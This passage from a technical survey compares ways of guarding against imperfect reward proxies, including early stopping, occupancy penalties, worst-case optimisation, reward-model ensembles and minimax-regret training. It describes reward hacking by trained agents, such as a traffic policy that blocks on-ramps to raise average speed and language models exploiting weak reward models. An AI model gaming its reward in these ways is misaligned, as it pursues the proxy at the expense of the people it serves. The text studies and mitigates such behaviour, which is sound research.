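Because of the exponential, large reward cuts count heavily towards the limit, so the opponent cannot cut any single reward by much. The largest cut is $4.6\alpha$ for a pair with $d = 0.01$ and $13.8\alpha$ for a pair with $d = 10^{-6}$. In the set $R_\varepsilon$, the corresponding cuts are $10\varepsilon$ and $1{,}000\varepsilon$. Choosing between the two penalties therefore means deciding how wrong the proxy could be about rare behaviour.

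### Goodhart effects and early stopping

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often this happens in MDPs. They generated gridworlds, trees and random MDPs, drew a true reward function and an unrelated one, and blended the two into proxies at increasing distances from the true one. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

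Their explanation is geometric. An optimiser moves through the polytope of occupancy measures in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face, then slides along it. If the true reward is at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the proxy, the initial movement increases both rewards. The slide goes in a new direction, which may be at more than 90 degrees to the true reward, and then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

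This leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows only that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. (Karwowski and colleagues measure angles after removing the parts of each reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies.) If the current movement makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$, so the movement may be harmful once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. This happens when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times its highest possible rate. With $\theta = 30$ degrees, training stops when this rate falls to half its maximum. If the rate only decreases during training, the policy at that point has the highest guaranteed value of any on the path.

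Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective whose solution is the best policy overall. Let $f_\parallel$ be the component of $f$ in the direction of the proxy and $f_\perp$ the rest. With reward functions scaled to length 1, the worst case over the set is

$$\cos\theta \; f_\parallel \;-\; \sin\theta\; \|f_\perp\|,$$

which is again the proxy value minus a penalty.

In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It gave up less when $\theta$ was small. The rule stops as soon as further optimisation would lower the reward under one function in the set, even though it would still raise the reward under most of the others. If the true angle is larger than the assumed $\theta$, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as optimising the proxy without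 limit.

### Correlated proxies

The angle in this rule gives every state the same weight, including states the designer never considered. A correlation over the states that a reference policy visits is also the cosine of an angle, but it ignores states the policy does not visit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define both a reasonable proxy and reward hacking. A proxy is $\rho$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over state-action pairs drawn from the reference policy's occupancy measure, is $\rho > 0$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy.

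In one of their test environments, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true objective is a short total commute. Average speed is a good proxy under normal driving, because faster traffic gets people home sooner. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars already on the motorway go faster while the others wait indefinitely.

Write $p$ for the amount by which a policy's proxy value exceeds that of the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under $d$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true value, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

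$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(p - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\;\chi^2(f \,\|\, d)}\right),$$

provided the policy goes nowhere that the reference policy never goes. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the part in brackets. It estimates the ratio $f/d$ with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the reference policy's.

Standard training of language models instead penalises differences in the choice of action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this penalty can miss large differences in outcomes when actions have lasting effects. In their insulin environment, giving only slightly less insulin at each step leads to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The two approaches are equivalent for chatbots, because a chatbot's whole response counts as a single action, but they will differ for agents that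 use tools over many steps.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, in units that differ between tasks.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | speed, not commute time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
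| Insulin (thousands) | stresses cost over health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | bonus for standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

In every task, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, and adding the $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy did better. Its advantage over the KL penalty is clear for insulin and tomatoes, but for the language model the difference is 0.13, less than one standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). Each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer without access to the true reward could not have found.

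### Maximin over every correlated reward

ORPO uses a lower bound on the gain, which may be loose. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) solve for the exact worst case in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their reward set contains every function that, under the reference policy, has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation. Setting the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 does not affect which policy is best.

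Liu and colleagues find the worst function with Lagrange multipliers, one for each of the three constraints. The answer can also be read off the geometry. Let $P$ be the proxy, shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under $d$. Every function in the set can be written as

$$R = \rho\, P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; U,$$

where $U$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$. The opponent is free to choose only $U$. It points $U$ against whatever part of the shift from $d$ to $f$ the proxy does not account for. That part has length $\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$, so the guaranteed gain over the reference policy is

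$$\rho\, p \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(f \,\|\, d) - p^2}.$$

This has the same form as the worst case Karwowski and colleagues derived, but with $\rho$ in place of $\cos\theta$ and distances weighted by the reference policy.

The extra term $p^2$ can change which policy wins. Take $\rho = 0.6$, a policy A with $p = 2$ and $\chi^2 = 5$, and a policy B with $p = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$. ORPO's score is $2 - 0.8\sqrt 5 \approx 0.21$ for A and $1 - 0.8 = 0.20$ for B, so it prefers A. The exact guarantees are $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$ for A and $0.6$ for B, so B is better. Policy B shifts its visits exactly in proportion to the proxy reward, so the opponent cannot push its return below $\rho p = 0.6$.

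Liu and colleagues trained policies on versions of the same five tasks. They compared their method, Max-Min, with ORPO and with ORPO*, a variant that trains the discriminator much more thoroughly. The worst-case scores in the table are in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. They exclude trajectories that reach state-action pairs the reference policy never visited.

| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO* | Worst case: Max-Min |
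|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 |

Max-Min has the best worst-case score in four tasks, as expected, since it trains on that score. ORPO has the higher true reward in traffic, tomatoes and the language-model task. Max-Min benefits from Liu and colleagues picking the $\rho$ for each task that gave it its best worst-case score, while ORPO benefits from settings found by a search that used the true reward.

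A more serious problem is that all of the worst-case scores are negative. Copying the reference policy gives $p = 0$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, so its worst-case score is exactly 0. None of the trained policies is therefore the maximin policy for its reward set, and the proven lower bound on the gain in true reward is not useful for them. The likely cause is that training only approximates the objective, using a learned estimate of $f/d$ that is hardest to get right for rare pairs.

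The results also depend heavily on $\rho$. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the four tasks that don't involve a language model. In 23 of these 36 settings, the Max-Min policy had a lower true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. ORPO's policy did worse than the reference policy in 21 settings, in some of them by a tiny margin. In traffic, Max-Min beat the reference policy only when $\rho$ was 0.3 or 0.4.

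The Linear Max-Min variant, which uses a narrower reward set, gave better results. In this variant, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. In the pandemic task, it raised the true reward to −9.9, and its worst case over the linear set was 0.65 above the reference policy. In traffic, the worst case was 0.20 above. When Liu and colleagues built the linear set from the features of the true reward, some of which the agent had not seen in training, these worst cases fell to −0.17 and −0.12. A designer can also use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy exploits. In traffic, the largest weight usually went to the distance between vehicles.

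Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value of $\rho$, or estimating it from a sample of state-action pairs for which someone can supply the true reward. They also propose minimax regret over $\rho$ itself, but leave it to future work. For each value of $\rho$, the regret would be the best achievable guarantee minus the guarantee of the chosen policy.

### Reward-model ensembles

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict which response they would prefer. A policy that optimises the reward model's scores too hard finds responses that the model scores too highly. The usual maximin remedy is to train several reward models and be cautious where their scores differ.

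Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If four models score a response 2 and a fifth scores it −3, the mean is 1, the lowest score is −3, and the mean minus half the variance is −1. Taking the lowest score separately for each response is the same as the per-step minimum in inverse reward design.

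Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward, and built ensembles of five much smaller models that differed only in their random seeds. They mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. When the policy picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the true score by about 75% over a single model. Optimising the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimisation, but neither cautious rule did. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, while a single model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

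The lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. If all five give a bad response a score of 2, the mean, the lowest score and the variance-penalised score are all 2. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seeds.

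*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores. It derives three combination rules, the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty, as truncations or limits of one expression. An expression of this kind is $-\frac{1}{k}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-k r}]$, which is close to the mean minus $k/2$ times the variance for small $k$ and approaches the lowest score as $k$ grows.

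*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. Each trained policy implies a reward, which is higher for responses that training made more likely. Comparisons do not determine the zero point of these rewards, so the method subtracts each reward's average over the dataset's responses to the same prompt before taking the minimum.

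*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains a bound that explains why averaging helps. Training on a proxy and training on the true reward lead to similar results if the two functions differ little on average over the original model's responses. This average difference is the weighted distance that defines $R_\varepsilon$. The paper also gives the rate at which an averaged ensemble improves as it grows, when its members come from some distribution, such as repeated training runs. But averaging more runs doesn't remove an error common to all of them, because the average approaches the mean of the distribution, which includes that error.

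*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement between judges is evidence of errors particular to each judge, but not of an error they all share. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, for example, averaging five judges reduces the variance of the error by only 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often all the models fail together, according to work by Chen that the paper cites.

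Two experiments from 2026 support this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve problems from other models' judgments instead of from correct answers. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell, as had happened with a single judge. In Liu and colleagues' language-model task, an ensemble reached a true reward of 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.32 for Max-Min and 16.51 for ORPO.

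*UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles also take more computation to train or run. It reviews earlier work that reduced this computation by having the members share all of a network except the final layer, but ensembles whose members differed in more of the network were more effective against reward hacking.

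## What each rule does in unfamiliar states

A $\chi^2$ penalty keeps an agent out of any state its reference policy never visits, whatever that state contains. Maximin, minimax regret and the tail-risk rules need no reference policy. Whether they let an agent enter an unfamiliar state depends on the state's possible values under the reward set and, for the tail-risk rules, on the probability of each value.

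### The possible gain and the possible loss

Suppose an agent chooses between a familiar route, whose value is the same under every reward function, and an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar route may be worth up to $U$ more or up to $D$ less than the familiar one, where $U$ and $D$ are positive. In the gold case $U = 44$ and $D = 11$, and in the lava case $U = 4$ and $D = 106$.

As in the route example, a maximin agent never takes the unfamiliar route, however large $U$ is and however small $D$ is.

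A minimax-regret agent takes the unfamiliar route with some probability $q$. Its regret is $qD$ if the route is bad and $(1-q)U$ if it is good. Raising $q$ increases one regret and lowers the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

$$q = \frac{U}{U+D}, \qquad \text{maximum regret} = \frac{UD}{U+D}.$$

This gives the 80% in the gold case and the 3.6% in the lava case. An agent that cannot randomise takes the unfamiliar route if $U$ is larger than $D$, so its maximum regret is the smaller of the two. Randomising therefore never cuts the maximum regret by more than half.

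Economists use the same formula to choose between medical treatments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general version, which Manski studied in 2009. Treatment A is worth between $\ell_A$ and $h_A$, and treatment B between $\ell_B$ and $h_B$. The share of patients who should receive B is

$$\frac{h_B - \ell_A}{(h_B - \ell_A) + (h_A - \ell_B)}.$$

If the value of A is known, so that $\ell_A = h_A$, this reduces to $U/(U+D)$. According to *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), for missing data, the rule gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is better under every possibility. A minimax-regret agent that can randomise therefore always has some chance of entering an unfamiliar state that might be better.

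A planner who splits patients between treatments makes both kinds of error but limits the size of each. A robot that crosses the Field once gets either the whole gain or the whole loss, so the argument for mixing is much stronger for a fleet of delivery robots than for a single trip. Even with many patients, as Manski notes, laws or norms that require equal treatment often rule out splitting. The planner then has to give everyone the treatment that at least half of them would have received under the split.

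The other rules depend on the probability $p$ that the unfamiliar route is bad. An expected-value planner takes the route if $(1-p)U > pD$, or equivalently if $p < U/(U+D)$. This threshold equals the probability that the minimax-regret agent enters.

A planner that maximises CVaR looks at the worst share $\tau$ of cases. If $p$ is below $\tau$, that share contains all the bad cases and fills up with good ones, and its average beats the familiar route if $(\tau - p)U$ exceeds $pD$. The planner therefore enters if

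$$p < \tau\,\frac{U}{U+D}.$$

A CVaR planner that averages over the worst 10% of cases ($\tau = 0.1$) enters only if the probability of harm $p$ is below one tenth of the threshold an expected-value planner uses. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the CVaR rule becomes maximin. A VaR planner enters whenever $p$ is at most $\tau$, whatever $U$ and $D$ are.

| Rule | Gold case | Lava case |
|---|---|---|
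| Expected value | enters if $p < 0.8$ | enters if $p < 0.036$ |
| VaR, worst 10% | enters if $p \le 0.1$ | enters if $p \le 0.1$ |
| CVaR, worst 10% | enters if $p < 0.08$ | enters if $p < 0.0036$ |
| Minimax regret | enters 80% of the time | enters 3.6% of the time |
| Maximin | never enters | never enters |

CVaR separates the two cases sensibly, but only if $p$ is about right, and in unfamiliar states $p$ comes from the prior.

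### Large stakes and implied beliefs

The minimax-regret formula depends only on the ratio of $U$ to $D$. When they are equal, the agent enters half the time, whether both are 1 or both are a million. A designer might accept those odds for a scratched floor but not for a collapsed building. Squaring the regret of each run before averaging makes the agent more careful about large losses. It then enters with probability $U^2/(U^2+D^2)$, which is only 0.14% in the lava case, but it still enters half the time when $U$ and $D$ are equal.

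The coin flip can be defended because, if $U$ and $D$ are in the same units, an agent that always refuses to cross gives up as much in good cases as it saves in bad ones. This defence is weaker if one error is easier to correct than the other. An agent that stays on the Road can usually cross the Field later, when someone may have found out what it is like, but nobody can undo a crossing that ruins the ground. A model of a single choice omits this difference unless the designer includes it in the values of the routes.

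The least favourable prior for the regret game puts probability $D/(U+D)$ on good ground. Under this prior the expected gain from entering is zero, so every mix of the two routes is equally good on average. Only the mix with $q = U/(U+D)$ has the same expected regret whether the ground is good or bad.

These probabilities would be strange beliefs about the world. In the lava case, they make good ground 96% likely. If the possible loss were 10,600 instead of 106, they would make it 99.96% likely, so the worse the hazard, the more probable it is that the ground is safe. This happens because the least favourable prior is the one that makes the choice hardest, and the choice is only hard if a severe hazard is improbable. The equivalence is mathematically useful, but it gives no reason to think that a minimax-regret agent acts on sensible beliefs.

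Work on treatment choice contains similar results. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) cites Stoye's finding that the least favourable prior is concentrated on two effects of equal size and opposite sign. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) reports that when the data do not fully determine how well a treatment works, the least favourable prior can make the data uninformative about which treatment is better. This happens whenever the rule that minimises the largest average regret splits patients between treatments.

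### When caution fails

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Brown and colleagues similarly object to a robot that refuses to cross a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava.

Under maximin, the lower bound on an unfamiliar terrain's reward determines how long a detour the agent will take to avoid it. Suppose each step on familiar ground has a reward of −1 and an unfamiliar cell may have a reward as low as −10. A maximin robot will take up to nine familiar steps to avoid one unfamiliar cell. If the prior allows a reward of −1,000, it will take up to 999. For a terrain that nobody considered, the bound is usually the limit of a prior chosen for convenience.

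When every route crosses unfamiliar ground, a robot whose reference point is standing still may never move and so never do its job. Standing still may also be unsafe, for example if the robot is a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

If the agent has to move, its choice under maximin can be arbitrary. Suppose there are two unfamiliar exits, both worth −100 at worst. At best, one is worth 10 and the other 10,000. Maximin ranks them equally, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If the first exit were worth −99 at worst, maximin would choose it.

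Minimax regret can also be too cautious if there are many unfamiliar options. Suppose there are $n$ Fields, each of which may be good or bad independently of the others. An agent leaves the Road with probability $q$ and spreads this probability evenly over the Fields. If the opponent makes exactly one Field good, the agent's regret is

$$U - \frac{q}{n}\,U + q\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)D.$$

This rises with $q$ whenever $(n-1)D$ exceeds $U$, so the agent is better off staying on the Road. Spreading the probability unevenly does not help, because the opponent can choose the Field the agent is least likely to enter as the good one. With six Fields like the one in the gold case, the agent never leaves the Road, although it would cross a single such Field 80% of the time. At equal stakes, three Fields are enough to keep it there. If all the Fields share the same ground, their number makes no difference.

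### Exploitability and extreme reward functions

The exploitability of a policy is the loss that the least favourable reward function in the set can cause, measured from the best guarantee:

$$\max_{g \in F}\min_{r \in R} r \cdot g \;-\; \min_{r \in R} r \cdot f.$$

A maximin policy has an exploitability of zero. In the two-route problem, a policy that enters with probability $q$ has an exploitability of $qD$. This is $D$ for an expected-value or CVaR planner that enters. For a minimax-regret agent it is $UD/(U+D)$, which stays below $U$ however large $D$ becomes, because the agent enters less often as the possible loss grows. In the lava case, the exploitability is 106 for a planner that enters and 3.85 for the minimax-regret agent, averaged over its random choices.

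Exploitability matters most when someone is trying to make things go badly, like the opponent who places sensors in the work of McMahan and colleagues. It also matters if other people can influence the reward set. Someone could keep a maximin agent out of a room just by making harm there seem possible, for instance by leaving a strange object in the doorway, or get a minimax-regret agent to enter just by making an enormous gain seem possible. The harm or gain does not have to be likely.

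A single badly chosen reward function can have the same effect by accident. If the lava case also includes a function under which the Road is worth −200 and the Field −199, both routes have their lowest value under that function. A maximin agent therefore crosses the Field every time, even though the Field is worth 106 less than the Road if the ground is bad. The minimax-regret agent still crosses 3.6% of the time, because its regret under the added function is at most 1.

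A jackpot function has the opposite effect. Suppose one replaces the gloomy function and makes the Road worth 6 and the Field 6,000. The possible gain rises to 5,994, and the minimax-regret agent crosses 98% of the time. The new function doesn't affect the maximin agent, which takes the Road.

Rules that use probabilities are less sensitive to very unlikely functions. At a probability of one in a thousand, the gloomy function makes up only one hundredth of the worst 10% of cases, and the jackpot function is not in that tail. But the jackpot function would still add about 6 to the Field's average relative to the Road's, which could change an expected-value planner's choice.

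A designer can check for this problem by examining the reward functions whose constraints hold with equality in the linear program's solution, since only those shape the policy. They give the policy its lowest value in a maximin program and its largest shortfall in a minimax-regret program. In the minimax-regret case, whether a function is among them depends as much on its units as on its content.

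### Hazards that the features miss

All of these rules depend on the reward set including the possibility of a hazard. If every reward function in the set rates a hazard as safe, the planner computes a zero or negative $D$, and even a maximin agent may enter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the red, green and blue values of a cell would be poor features for Lavaland. Suppose that the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red, all in pure colours, and that the reward is a weighted sum of the three values. Yellow is red plus green, so the reward of lava must be the target's reward minus the reward of grass. The designer in their experiment wanted 1 for the target and −0.2 for grass, so every reward function that matches those values gives lava 1.2, which is more than the target gets. Because the functions all give lava the same reward, none of the rules gives the planner a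 reason to avoid it.

A true reward outside the set weakens the two kinds of guarantee in different ways. Write the true reward as $r^* = r + \delta$, where $r$ is in the set and $\delta$ is the error. The policy's true value is

$$r^* \cdot f = r \cdot f + \delta \cdot f.$$

The maximin guarantee can therefore fail only because of errors in states that the agent visits. If errors occur only in unfamiliar states and are at most 1,000, an agent whose occupancy measure puts a total of 0.01 on those states falls at most 10 short of its guarantee. The regret guarantee can also fail because of states the agent never visits. If an unvisited state holds gold that no function in the set allows for, the best achievable value is higher than the planner calculates, which raises the true regret.

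An agent that rarely visits unfamiliar states therefore has some protection even if the set of reward functions is wrong, provided that it can recognise those states. It loses this protection too if a classifier labels lava as a target, because any later check that relies on the labels will classify the state as familiar.

### Minimax-regret training and goal misgeneralisation

Minimax regret can also be used to choose the situations in which an agent trains. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies it to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the main example, a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward in training as going to the cheese, so the mouse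 may learn either goal. The paper calls mazes "distinguishing" if the two goals lead to different behaviour in them.

They prove two results about training that finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training mazes are distinguishing, expected-value training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal whenever the goals conflict. Training that minimises the largest regret over all mazes cannot produce such a policy, because an adversary choosing the mazes would choose those where a corner-seeking mouse fails. Any policy this training accepts is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every possible mix of mazes.

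The experiments used three tasks on grids of 13 by 13 cells:

- In the corner task, the cheese was usually in the top left corner during training but could be anywhere in the test.
- In the dish task, the cheese was usually on a dish during training and usually away from it in the test.
- In the keys task, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce in training and plentiful in the test, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting them.

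The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws mazes from this fixed mixture. Two other methods train on a stored set of mazes with high estimated regret. Prioritised level replay selects from mazes it has drawn, and ACCEL also makes edited copies of them. Both need an estimate of the best achievable return in each maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used either the highest return the agent had achieved there or the true optimum, which they computed with a search algorithm.

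Domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of mazes in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods were robust at 1%. ACCEL with the true optimum was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. In the dish task, domain randomisation gave less protection after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

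The regret-based methods depend on good estimates of regret. In the keys task, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the agent's own best return. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in distinguishing mazes, so its estimated regret there was small and ACCEL did not select them. When training contained no distinguishing mazes, ACCEL worked only if its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

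Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin training, in which the adversary picks the mazes with the lowest return. In the corner task, about 80% of the stored mazes had unreachable cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. A maze with unreachable cheese has the lowest possible return but a regret of zero, so a regret-based method quickly discards it.

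These results concern regret over environments when the reward function is known. The agent sees which maze it is in, so one policy can be optimal in every maze and the minimax regret is zero. An agent choosing between Road and Field cannot see which reward function is true, so its maximum regret cannot fall below $UD/(U+D)$.

Unavoidable regret weakens the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that when an agent can see only part of its maze, training gives it no incentive to improve in situations where its regret is already below the unavoidable worst case. Suppose an opponent can pick the situation as well as the reward function, and the gold case is one of the situations. The gold case has an unavoidable regret of 8.8, so a minimax-regret agent may lose up to 8.8 in any other situation, even one where the right action is obvious. Beukman and colleagues proposed a refinement in 2024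 that could address this by continuing to reduce the smaller regrets.

The experiments also assume a reliable reward signal in the distinguishing mazes, which a designer who forgot about lava doesn't have. If the reward function accidentally favours lava, regret-based training would select mazes with lava and teach the agent to cross it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave rewards that are uncertain in rare situations to future work.

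### The rules side by side

In the table, $p$ is the probability that the unfamiliar route is bad and $\tau$ is the share of cases in the tail. The guarantees hold when the true reward is in the set and any probabilities a rule uses are correct.

| Rule | Does the agent enter? | Guarantee against loss | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | if $p < U/(U+D)$ | none for any single reward function | ignores how widely the rewards vary |
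| Maximin | never | value is at least the best guarantee | ignores gains, and one gloomy function can decide the choice |
| Worst case at each step | never | value is at least the computed total | combines the worst parts of different functions |
| Minimax regret | with probability $U/(U+D)$, or if $U > D$ without randomising | average shortfall is at most $UD/(U+D)$, or the smaller of $U$ and $D$ without randomising | gambles at equal stakes, and one jackpot function can decide the choice |
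| VaR | if $p \le \tau$ | value reached with probability at least $1-\tau$ | ignores the size of losses in the tail |
| CVaR | if $p < \tau U/(U+D)$ | average value over the worst share $\tau$ | relies on a probability for which there may be no evidence |
| Proxy with a $\chi^2$ penalty | never, if the reference policy never does | lower bound on the gain over the reference policy | avoids gold and lava alike |

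## Asking about the reward, and the two rules compared in experiments

Every rule so far takes the reward set $R$ as given. If someone who knows the true reward can answer questions, the planner can shrink $R$ before it acts. In the route example, one answer about the Field can be enough to make maximin and minimax regret agree. People tire of questions, so the planner has to choose good ones, and its planning rule affects which questions seem worth asking.

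### Bound queries

In the gold case, suppose the Field could be worth anything between −5 and 50. A bound query asks whether an unknown reward is at least some number $b$, usually the midpoint of its interval, which is 22.5 here. If the answer is yes, the Field is certainly better than the Road, and the maximum regret falls from 8.8 to 0. If the answer is no, the Field is worth between −5 and 22.5. The minimax-regret agent then crosses it 60% of the time, with a maximum regret of 6.6, and can ask again.

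A better question would be whether the Field is worth at least 6, the value of the Road, because either answer settles the choice. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback that guarantees the largest reduction in worst-case error, whatever the answer. Applied to regret in the gold case, that criterion picks a threshold of 6. An MDP with dozens of uncertain rewards rarely has such an obvious threshold, so planners use simpler strategies.

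Regan and Boutilier tested two of them. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward of a state-action pair. One strategy, halving the largest gap, asks about the pair with the largest $\Delta(s,a)$. The other, the current-solution strategy, asks about the pair with the largest

$$\max\{f(s,a),\, g(s,a)\}\;\Delta(s,a),$$

where $f$ is the occupancy measure of the current minimax-regret policy and $g$ that of the adversary's policy. A gap of 100 in a state that both policies visit with a discounted frequency of 0.01 counts as 1, while a gap of 5 in a state with a frequency of 4 counts as 20.

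The adversary's policy matters because it visits places where the planner might be missing reward. In the lava case, an agent that cannot randomise takes the Road, so its own visits give the Field a weight of zero. The adversary's policy crosses the Field on good ground, so the planner asks about it. The weighting is only a heuristic, because the strategy may ask about a pair that both policies visit equally often, even though that pair's reward adds the same amount to both values and cannot cause any regret.

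A maximin planner has no rival policy to guide its questions, because its opponent picks only a reward function. If it weights each reward gap by its own visits, the Field's gap gets zero weight in the gold case because the planner never goes there. The Road's reward is already known, so the planner asks nothing and always takes the Road, even if the Field is worth 50.

Independent intervals make this worse because maximin then plans as if every reward were at its lower bound. A "no" answer lowers an upper bound, so it changes neither the plan nor the guarantee. The planner also needs only one action in each state, so with ten states and five actions, at least 40 of the 50 rewards have zero weight at any time. The questions may therefore never reveal that one of the unused actions is better.

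### Maximin against minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, using simulated answers to bound queries. Using minimax regret and the current-solution strategy, the planner found near-optimal policies in fewer than 50 queries and reached zero regret in fewer than 100 on average, which is under two for each of the 50 rewards.

It got there with 67.8% of the initial uncertainty about the reward still in place, compared with 15.6% under the strategy of halving the largest gap. If uncertainty means the total width of the intervals, that is roughly what would remain after narrowing a third of them almost to a point and leaving the rest alone. Many rewards belong to actions that would be poor choices wherever the reward fell in its interval, so asking about them wastes the user's time.

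On the server-allocation task (90 states, 10 actions), the regret-based planner had almost no regret left after 200 queries and had examined about 12% of the reward space. The maximin planner examined 68%. In their 2011 paper, Regan and Boutilier call minimax regret much more effective than maximin at guiding queries.

The experiments support that claim for problems like these, but they favour minimax regret in one important way because the reward intervals were independent. Maximin therefore used only the lower bounds and ignored answers that lowered an upper bound. If the rewards were linked, those answers could also help maximin. In the one-state example, the two rewards always add up to 1, so a user who says that the first is below one half also implies that the second is above one half, and a maximin planner can use that. The comparison does not show how large the advantage of minimax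 regret would be with linked rewards.

The problems were also small, and the simulated user never made a mistake. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. A wrong answer to a bound query removes the true reward from $R$, after which the planner may report zero regret for a poor policy. If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, 100 answers would all be right only 37% of the time. The questions also get harder, because the midpoints close in on the true value and the user has to judge finer differences.

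The remaining uncertainty about rewards is harmless only in the MDP for which the planner asked its questions. If the robot moves to another building, some of the actions it never asked about may become attractive, and it has to start asking again. Under either rule, the planner never asks about a hazard that its model of the building leaves out.

Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, tested both query strategies on other problems, always with minimax regret as the planning rule. In their random MDPs, with 20 to 50 states, the agent knew only that the rewards of two thirds of the states lay between −1,000 and 1,000. They compared bound queries with advice, in which the user names the best action in a state. Over ten rounds, bound queries reduced the agent's maximum regret much more. But advice did better under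 the user's true reward, quickly bringing the policy close to the right one. A bound query narrows the set wherever the adversary could exploit it, whereas advice comes from the true reward and so gives information about that function in particular. Maximum regret can therefore be a poor measure of how well the agent is doing for its actual user.

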